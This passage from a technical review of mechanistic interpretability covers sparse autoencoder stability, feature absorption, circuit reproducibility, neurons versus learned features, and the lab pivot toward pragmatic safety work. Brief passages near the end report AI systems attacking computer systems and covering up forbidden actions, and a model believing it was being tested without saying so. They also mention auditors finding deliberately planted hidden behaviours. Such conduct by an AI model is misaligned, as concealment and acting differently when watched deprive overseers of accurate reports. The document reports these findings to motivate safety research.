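At k = 256, 69% of the features were never active. These dead features do not explain the whole drop, because only about 16% of the live features were stable.

The best single predictor of whether a feature was stable was neighbour crowding, a feature's average cosine similarity to the ten nearest features in its own dictionary. At k = 64, it ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 82% of the time, while activation frequency did so 61% of the time. Combining six such statistics raised the figure to 87%. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it reached 77%, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to that model.

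Lim and colleagues had expected features in crowded regions to be less stable, since a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose between directions. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. This is evidence against another explanation they considered, that crowded features only seem stable because some direction in the other dictionary is bound to be close. Their result need not conflict with the subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found, which still had an effective dimension of around 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. That leaves enough room for unstable features to lie far apart.

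Lim and colleagues used the same data in the same order for all their runs, which probably made the dictionaries more alike. Two features with matching activations may still have different causal roles in the model.

### Training for stability

The choice of SAE makes a large difference. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same GPT-2 activations. Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

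| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The ReLU SAE was the most stable but reconstructed the activations least accurately. Longer training made TopK SAEs more stable up to a point, but about 8% of the features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

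Gerasimov and colleagues then built a dictionary from several runs by pooling the features, removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and training the result briefly. This dictionary reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable features. The brief training made some features less stable again, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction. Other groups have tried anchoring features to examples in the data, ordering the features by importance, and training on text written by the model itself.

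*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) adds a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, this raised the share of live features that recurred across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%, but it also killed about 90% of the features. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary that remains, but they did not compare the penalized SAE with an ordinary one of that size.

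Jedryszek and Crook's starting point of under 2% is far below the 64% that Lim and colleagues found in the same layer of the same model. Jedryszek and Crook required both encoder and decoder directions to match, but fewer than 10% of their features matched even on the decoder alone. Their dictionary was twice as large as Lim and colleagues', and other training choices may also have differed. A stability figure therefore applies to a particular training recipe, not to every SAE trained on the same model.

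### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often replaces one feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In an early example, a feature for base64 text (data encoded as letters and digits) split into three in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports separate features for words starting with "L" and with "l". Splitting does little harm if the researcher can recognise the parts, though one node in a circuit may become two.

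Feature absorption is harder to notice. In the previous section's example, a feature for words starting with "s" is not active on "short". This arrangement reduces the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with s" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "short" activates both with strength 1. With one SAE feature for each direction, the penalty counts a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2. If the "short" feature instead points halfway between them, it can rebuild the same activation alone with a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41, and the general feature can be inactive on that word.

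Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one occurred only with another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature into the more specific one.

The researchers then examined the word "short" in Gemma-2-2B. The specific feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with s" direction as the general feature's was, but the specific feature activated about five times as strongly. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers first removed the "starts with s" component from its direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model thus used the first-letter information as usual, but the dictionary represented that information in the specific feature instead of the general one.

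Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred language model SAEs they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. A circuit for spelling could therefore contain different nodes for "short" and "snake" even if the model handles both words the same way.

### Is there a right size?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further. They compared SAEs on GPT-2 with 768 to 98,304 features by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one.

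If adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one improved the reconstruction, the smaller SAE had been missing that information. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already represented the information, and the new feature duplicated it. Such a feature could be swapped with the similar features in the smaller SAE. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 to the nearest feature in the smaller SAE separated the two cases fairly well. The larger SAEs contained both kinds of feature, so the smaller ones were incomplete.

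But some features in the larger dictionaries combined several features of a smaller SAE, so the larger dictionaries were not simply more complete versions of the smaller ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, and it uses two of them to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so it uses only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, even though it has lost the separate features for "blue" and "square".

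Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This shows that the feature's direction can be divided, but not that GPT-2 assembles it from those parts. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether basic units exist, and recommend trying several SAE sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

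The share of a dictionary's features that reappear in larger dictionaries also varies. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) looked for each feature of a small dictionary in larger ones, using transformers that process descriptions of molecules. In early layers, more than 80% of the features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.9, while in other comparisons the share was 55–65%.

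### Random networks and random dictionaries

If features reflect what a model has learned, an SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing should look worse. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues report that the features could still receive plausible automatic descriptions. A language model writes each description from texts that activate the feature, and the description's score measures how well it predicts the feature's activity on other texts. One likely reason is that a random network still gives different words different activations, so a feature can respond to one word or a group of words.

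This refutes the argument that a feature must reflect learned computation because it has a good description, but it does not show that the features of trained models are meaningless. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a random GPT-2 and found that some descriptions again scored highly, but very few features were stable across seeds. Stability can therefore distinguish a trained network from a random one even when descriptions cannot. It does not prove that a model uses a feature, since different seeds might yield features for the same pattern because it is common in the text, even if it is irrelevant to the model's output.

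Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they did the same with the encoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, they trained the decoder directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. The table compares the scores they highlight for these baselines with those of fully trained SAEs.

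| Measure | Baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The fully frozen versions did worse on several measures, explaining about 60% of the variance and scoring around 0.6 on changing facts. But in one comparison, a frozen decoder detected concepts as well as a trained one, with a score of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

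Training can still substantially change the soft-frozen SAE's random starting directions. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a component of length 0.6 along any perpendicular direction. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The SAE's encoder was trained without any such constraint. The close scores show that these benchmarks barely distinguish a freely trained dictionary from a heavily constrained one. They do not show that trained features are random, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a rejection of SAEs.

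Their test on artificial data is a more direct challenge, using activations in 100 dimensions built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none. Researchers therefore cannot use reconstruction quality to tell whether a dictionary has found the right features. Stability may not be a reliable guide either, since TopK did best here despite being among the less stable types across seeds.

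Marks and colleagues removed gender-related features from a classifier, and their experiment needs a similar control. Repeating it with a partly frozen dictionary would show how much of its success depends on learning the dictionary's directions freely.

### What happens to the circuit

Changing the dictionary affects a circuit's connections as well as its nodes. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how well one seed's attribution graph can be rebuilt from another's. The graphs link TopK features in layer 3 of Pythia-70M to features in layer 4. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than a graph without connections.

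Matching features one to one gave a score of only 0.22. Expressing each feature as a combination of several features from the other dictionary raised it to 0.57. The score was 0.85 for connections between active features, the part of the graph that researchers normally look at. But it fell to 0.47 when the other seed's graph also included only its own active features, as published graphs do.

Much of this loss comes from the cutoff in the TopK rule. If k = 2 and three features have scores of 3.00, 1.01 and 1.00, only the first two are active. Lowering the second score by 0.02 turns that feature off and raises the third feature's activation from 0 to 1.00. For SAEs trained with different seeds, adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random 10% recovered 11%. Two graphs can therefore differ more than the connections underlying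 them. The loss was almost as large between two SAEs that had the same starting weights but saw the data in a different order, so fixing the seed would not remove the problem.

The cutoff also matters within a single dictionary. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. An ordinary attribution graph leaves out these changes. When Li included them, the typical error in predicting the next layer's features fell from 0.74 to 0.12, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. But when Li put the predicted features back into the model, they predicted its choice of verb forms less accurately than the ordinary graph's features did. The features that switch on and off exaggerate the change in the model's activations, and a change in the SAE's reconstruction error normally cancels the excess. Two feature graphs can therefore differ without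 a comparable difference in the model's behaviour.

Nodes in the late layers of an attribution graph are probably more reproducible than nodes in the early layers. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiments, most of the features that recurred across seeds matched single neurons. Transcoder features of this kind made up at least 40% of the graph nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one of the transcoders they tested. In early layers, the share was a third or less.

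Broader conclusions can also hold when the features change. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve equations from physics and measured how narrowly causal effects were localised. This measure stayed stable across networks with different seeds, even where the SAE features changed with the SAE's seed.

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, proposes reporting only the part of a circuit that does not depend on the researcher's choices. CIRCUS computes one attribution graph, prunes it with B different pairs of thresholds, and gives each edge e a stability score

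s(e) = (number of pruned graphs that contain e) / B

CIRCUS then keeps only the edges with s(e) = 1, which are the edges that appear in every pruned graph. On one prompt in the main experiment, three pairs of thresholds gave graphs of 625, 6,917 and 25,478 edges. The consensus had 625 edges and retained 78% of the influence on the output, so it was the same as the smallest graph. With 25 pairs of thresholds, the consensus had 180 edges and retained 72% of the influence.

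Parekh also tested the consensus by zeroing a random half of all positions, then restoring clean activations at the consensus layers and token positions. On 17 of 20 prompts, this recovered more of the right answer's logit than restoring matched positions outside the consensus. The same was true on 13 prompts when the corrupted values came from other prompts instead of being zeros.

CIRCUS varies only the pruning thresholds, although Parekh names the choice of dictionary as a source of uncertainty. All the pruned graphs come from the same transcoder, so an edge with a perfect stability score could still disappear if someone retrained the transcoder with another seed. Parekh leaves combining several transcoders to future work. That would require matching features across dictionaries, and Li's score of 0.22 suggests that one-to-one matching would lose most of the graph.

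## Do heads, neurons and features give the same account?

Heads, MLP blocks and neurons are parts of the network itself, so a circuit made of them does not depend on how a dictionary was trained. Researchers still have to choose which of these units to use. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani built one set of circuits from heads and MLP blocks and another from individual neurons for the same tasks, and the two sets had almost opposite strengths.

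### Consistency and specificity

A circuit is consistent if mostly the same units matter across examples of a task, and specific if it differs from the circuits of unrelated tasks. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee either property. A circuit that included every MLP block might reproduce the model's behaviour on many tasks but reveal little about how the model does any one of them.

Li and Subramani used six tasks: two-digit addition, logical expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC. Their five models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every unit with EAP-IG or RelP and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit, C_i. The task's circuit S contains the units that appear in at least half of these. Consistency is then

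reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

Suppose three examples have the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, f, g}. The task's circuit is {a, b, c}, which covers three quarters of each of the first two circuits and half of the third, so reuse averages 67%. If the top 10% of units were chosen at random for each example, hardly any unit would appear in half of the examples, and reuse would be close to zero.

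To measure necessity, they set the task's circuit to zero and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy after the same treatment of a random set of other units, matched in size and type. Necessity is the difference divided by the intact model's accuracy. For specificity, let D(A, B) be the drop in accuracy on task A after ablating the circuit of task B. The specificity gap is

gap(A) = D(A, A) − average of D(A, B) over the other tasks B

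A gap of zero means that the task's own circuit is no more important to it than the circuits of other tasks are.

| Circuit | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

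Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons showed the opposite pattern. This contrast held whether activations were replaced with zeros or averages, and under stricter definitions of the task's circuit. When a unit had to appear in 85% of the examples to count as part of the circuit, mean reuse under EAP-IG was still 60.8% for heads and MLP blocks, but effectively zero for neurons.

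Consistency also changed during pretraining. Across the published checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and declined afterwards.

### Why coarse circuits overlap

Much of the overlap between tasks comes from the MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is 24 components. On addition, an average of 23.7 of the 24 components that EAP-IG selected were MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contain 24 of the 26 MLP blocks must share at least 22 of them, whatever the tasks are. A model that has lost nearly all its MLP blocks will also fail at most things, so the specificity test can show little difference.

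This arithmetic explains less in the other models. Across pairs of tasks, the shared part made up 83% and 88% of the two circuits combined in the Gemma models, but 45–49% in the Llama and Qwen models. The specificity gap under EAP-IG was still below 3 points in all five models.

Li and Subramani also divided each pair of circuits into a shared core and the components exclusive to one task, using only components that appeared in the circuit of every example. Ablating the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the exclusive components usually harmed other tasks about as much as their own, so the components left after removing the shared core were generally not task-specific. The exception was addition, whose exclusive components accounted for 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

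In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of the three heads attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, as heads often do when there is no information to move. The other two attend to whichever tokens matter for the task.

These results complicate the argument that a model reuses an algorithm when its circuits for different tasks overlap. Merullo and colleagues made this argument after finding that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's IOI circuit were also used in a task about coloured objects. Overlap between related tasks is weaker evidence of reuse if unrelated tasks overlap too. But Li and Subramani allow that the shared core may be real and worth studying, since a model that applies the same retrieval operations everywhere would probably generalise better.

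These findings make a component's presence in the circuit for IOI weaker evidence that it does something particular to IOI. An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, and two tasks can both depend on the block without using the same neurons in it. The findings do not refute the original IOI circuit, because Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running and explained only the heads, and they supported the heads' roles with tests of what each class of head attends to and writes.

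### The search method matters more than the task

EAP-IG and RelP gave different circuits for the same task, with an average Jaccard index of 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56. If the circuits in each pair were the same size, the two methods' circuits for one task would share about 37% of their components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two tasks would share about 72%. Someone who compared circuits from different papers could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between behaviours.

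EAP-IG selected more components from early layers than RelP did and, in the Gemma models, far more MLP blocks. Li and Subramani took RelP's gradients on the corrupted prompt, which corresponds to restoring clean activations, while EAP-IG averages over points between the clean and corrupted prompts. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect the difference between restoring a behaviour and breaking it.

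Ablating RelP's coarse circuits did little more harm than ablating random components (necessity 0.11). For neurons, the two methods' circuits overlapped even less (Jaccard index 0.16) but were about equally necessary. Two small sets of neurons can evidently both matter to a task while sharing few members.

### Features behave like neurons

Li and Subramani tested whether learned features combine the strengths of both units. They studied Gemma-2-2B, using public SAEs with about 16,000 features for the residual stream after each layer. Like Marks and colleagues, they kept the SAEs' errors in place.

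Feature circuits were much like neuron circuits. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, while reuse for heads and MLP blocks was at least 91% on every task. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating another task's circuit did, by an additional 28.3% of the intact accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. SAEs four times as large gave similar results on the three tasks where they were tested.

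Most of the difference in reuse came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. This suggests that features can capture a recurring part of a calculation even when it is spread over different neurons in different sums.

The average feature circuit had 226 members, compared with 2,242 for neurons, and ablating either kind did about the same damage. Some of this tenfold difference comes from the set-up. Each example's circuit started with the top 10% of neurons or features. That meant about 24,000 of the 239,616 neurons but only roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features, because the 10% was taken from the 10,700 to 31,100 features whose activation differed between the clean and corrupted prompts.

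On IOI, where the reuse score was low, ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left the model's accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top features instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making the name at least thousands of times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example. A circuit built only from the recurring features would therefore omit the ones that solve the task.

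The feature results cover one model, and the SAEs left up to 53% of the variance unexplained in one layer. The researchers did not ablate the error terms, so the error terms could have carried some of the information that a removed feature represented.

### The case for neurons

Several studies in 2026 argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues with the non-profit laboratory Transluce, found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control a model's subject–verb agreement. Marks and colleagues had needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of a model's performance on agreement. The two figures measure different things, but the newer one makes it hard to argue that sparse circuits require learned features. The paper also found that, on questions like the one about Dallas, small groups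 of neurons carried steps such as mapping a city to its state.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata goes further and disputes the reason for learning features at all. Cammarata, now at the company Goodfire, was one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, which attributed neurons with several unrelated meanings to superposition. He now thinks this was a misreading.

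The dispute is about what a network does when it has too few neurons. Under superposition, it represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Cammarata argues that it instead groups related things more coarsely, so a small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has several for particular kinds of car. He trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones did group things more coarsely.

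He thinks the neurons in the original InceptionV1 were confusing because its architecture made the late layers learn badly and the early tools for studying them were weak. He retrained the model with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been interpretable, but he judged 99–100% of those in the retrained model's last layer easy to interpret.

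Cammarata also returned to the two best-known examples. *Zoom In* had described a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron recovers the feature from that set, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, he thinks the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars detects a V shape common to both.

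In a rough audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He argues that many apparently unrelated meanings develop from one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

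These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before it is ignored, as Cammarata concedes. For example, a critic could call the "do it yourself" neuron polysemantic, since a reader who saw only its strongest examples might find no common meaning. The retrained image models are better evidence, because superposition and coarse grouping predict different results when a network shrinks.

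### Testing the descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's companion study, tests part of the argument more formally. It covers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of many alternative MLP blocks.

The researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on every run. This increased the model's loss by only 2.9%, so most of the neurons' influence comes from their strongest activations. They then traced what drives each neuron and how later components use its output, and grouped its activations by these roles. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the researchers say some are genuinely polysemantic.

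Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using only a description, another model could

- tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy;
- simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the damage from ablating it, as a share of the damage that could be undone;
- write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

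The first test is fairly easy to pass. Random text seldom has anything to do with a specialised neuron, so even a vague description might be enough. The second test is much harder to pass by accident because it puts the predicted activations back into the model. A description that sounds right but gets the strength or timing of the activations wrong should score badly.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, came to a similar view by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron seems to combine unrelated things, and its automatic description did not mention "John".

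In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to interpret a neuron's output. The lens averages the model's derivatives over many positions in text to estimate how a vector in a middle layer affects the final tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy gradients to this average. Their improved version mostly works by discarding groups of activations that give poor readings. A neuron's apparent meaning may therefore depend on the lens used.

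In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model along neurons' output directions worked about as well as trained steering methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into a model.

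### What the critics dispute

*Media Monitor* reports two researchers' reactions to Cammarata's essay, as quoted in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they refer to different things. Someone could label nearly every neuron and still be unable to explain how thousands of them combine to answer one question. The low reuse of neuron circuits makes this a practical problem. If neurons stand for specific things, such as one ship or one politician, examples with different content should activate different neurons, and no short list of neurons will describe the task. Legible neurons would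 therefore not remove the trade-off between consistency and specificity, and might even help explain it.

In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (November 2026), the pseudonymous author testingthewaters raises a different objection by asking which texts Goodfire's results rest on. Safety researchers mostly want to understand behaviour that nobody expected, so testingthewaters proposes tests on gibberish, tokens known to make models malfunction, jailbreaks, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The author also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than someone could by just reading the prompt.

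### What features can show that neurons cannot

MLP blocks have neurons, but the residual stream and the queries and keys of attention heads do not, so a circuit of neurons explains little about why a head attends where it does. Researchers can train a dictionary of features on the activations at any of these points.

In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used features in this way to explain a change in attention. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

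They traced the change to heads that normally attend to the correct answer. Features for harmful content were active on the key side, at the positions the heads could attend to, while a feature associated with refusal was active on the query side, where the model was about to answer. These features interacted to lower attention to the correct answer. Pushing the model away from the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

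This account identifies the information that causes the heads to attend elsewhere, which a graph of heads or a graph of MLP neurons would not show. The researchers ask readers to treat it as preliminary. Wang and Veitch's warning about successful edits also applies here.

The evidence so far favours using heads, neurons and features for different purposes over choosing one of them. Heads show where a model moves information. Neurons provide a set of units for describing the MLP blocks that stays the same across studies. Features can describe the signals that pass between components, but the description depends on the dictionary used.

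### Dividing the weights instead

All these units divide a network's activations. Parameter decomposition divides its weights. It writes the weights W as a sum of pieces,

W = W₁ + W₂ + … + W_n

and trains the pieces so that only a few are needed on any one input. Ablating the others should leave the output unchanged. Each piece should also be simple, so that it is likely to do one job.

A small invented example shows how such pieces can differ from neurons. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and the weights

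[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

where a semicolon separates the rows. On the input (1, 1), the second piece contributes nothing, and the first gives the whole output, (4, 4). On the input (1, −1), the first piece contributes nothing, and the second gives (2, −2). The layer has two separate mechanisms, and both outputs take part in each, so examining one output at a time would not separate them.

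Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in 2025 and used it to recover the known mechanisms of several toy networks. Its appeal for circuit research is that a piece can span attention and MLP weights, or several layers, and is part of the weights that produce an activation, whereas an SAE feature describes only the resulting activation. But an optimiser finds the pieces using inputs and a complexity penalty that researchers choose, so the pieces need the same tests as dictionaries, including whether a second training run finds the same ones.

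### The laboratories change course

During this debate about units, the interpretability teams at two large laboratories moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Google DeepMind's team published negative results for SAEs in 2025. Ordinary linear probes had detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than probes built on SAE features, and the team made SAE research a lower priority.

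In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and six colleagues from that team explained their wider move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. They now measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for a safety goal and give a clear result. They advise starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and trying more complex ones only if these fail. Researchers can still use circuit analysis under this rule, but they have to show that it can do something the simpler methods cannot.

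In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda (2025) cites work at Anthropic on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness that it was being tested, where simple steering of activations was more effective than complex methods. He also has doubts about whether full understanding is feasible. Introducing an interview with him, the podcast host Robert Wiblin reported Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

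One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that nobody can predict how the most important scientific breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. If that is right, relying on proxy tasks could lead researchers to neglect the basic research that would eventually make circuits reliable.

A year later, Anthropic's team described how its own aims had changed in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim had been to decompose models completely into interpretable components and describe how these interact. Over the previous year, it had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at several levels of abstraction.

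Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer of their mistakes and deceptions. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were representing when they did so.

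Some of Anthropic's newer tools do not produce a graph. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful explanations, so the researchers checked such findings with independent methods. A description of an activation also does not identify the components that produced the activation.

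Anthropic has continued some work on how components connect. In the May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner reported that a feature's connections to later parts of a model help predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour. In the investigations that Lindsey describes, researchers also look for causes, specifically what in the context led a model to act as it did. They can sometimes find this out by changing the prompt or steering along one direction, without mapping the circuit between the context and the action.

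## Does the circuit change with the prompts and the settings of the search?

Researchers may use different prompts or search settings even when they study the same behaviour in the same network and divide the network into the same units. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a circuit is therefore a statistical estimate, and that researchers should report how much it would change if they drew a new sample of prompts.

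### A circuit as an estimate

Let S(e, x, x′) be the effect of patching edge e on the prompt x with its value from the corrupted prompt x′. A circuit for a whole task should contain the edges whose average effect is large over all the prompts that pose the task:

μ_e = E[ S(e, x, x′) ]

Nobody can run all those prompts, so researchers average over a sample and keep the edges with the highest averages. The sample average may differ from μ_e, and a small difference in an edge's average can determine whether the edge makes the cutoff.

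Méloux and colleagues first measured how much S varies from prompt to prompt. They computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on IOI and on the greater-than task (completing a year). For a typical edge, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean. When edge attribution patching (EAP) was used to estimate the effects, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so EAP adds noise of its own.

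An average can still be precise when the individual values vary this much. With 100 prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean, and a standard deviation equal to the mean gives 10%. Errors of that size would not remove an edge far above the cutoff, but they can change the order of edges with nearly equal averages. Repeated searches should therefore agree on the strongest edges and disagree about the weaker ones.

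### Drawing the prompts again

Bootstrap resampling estimates how much a result would vary between samples when researchers have only one sample. They draw prompts from that sample at random, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new set is as large as the original. For example, a resample of prompts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 might be 2, 2, 3, 5 and 5. A large resample contains about 63% of the original prompts on average. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 resamples for each model and task, and ran the whole EAP-IG search on each resample.

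They compared the resulting circuits in pairs by the Jaccard index, the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 14 have 26 different edges in total, so their index is 14/26, or 0.54. This is lower than the 70% of its edges that each circuit shares with the other.

The table gives the mean index under bootstrap resampling, on newly generated datasets, and on paraphrased prompts. The last column shows the circuits' error (the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differs from the full model's) under bootstrap resampling.

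| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases | Error (bootstrap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
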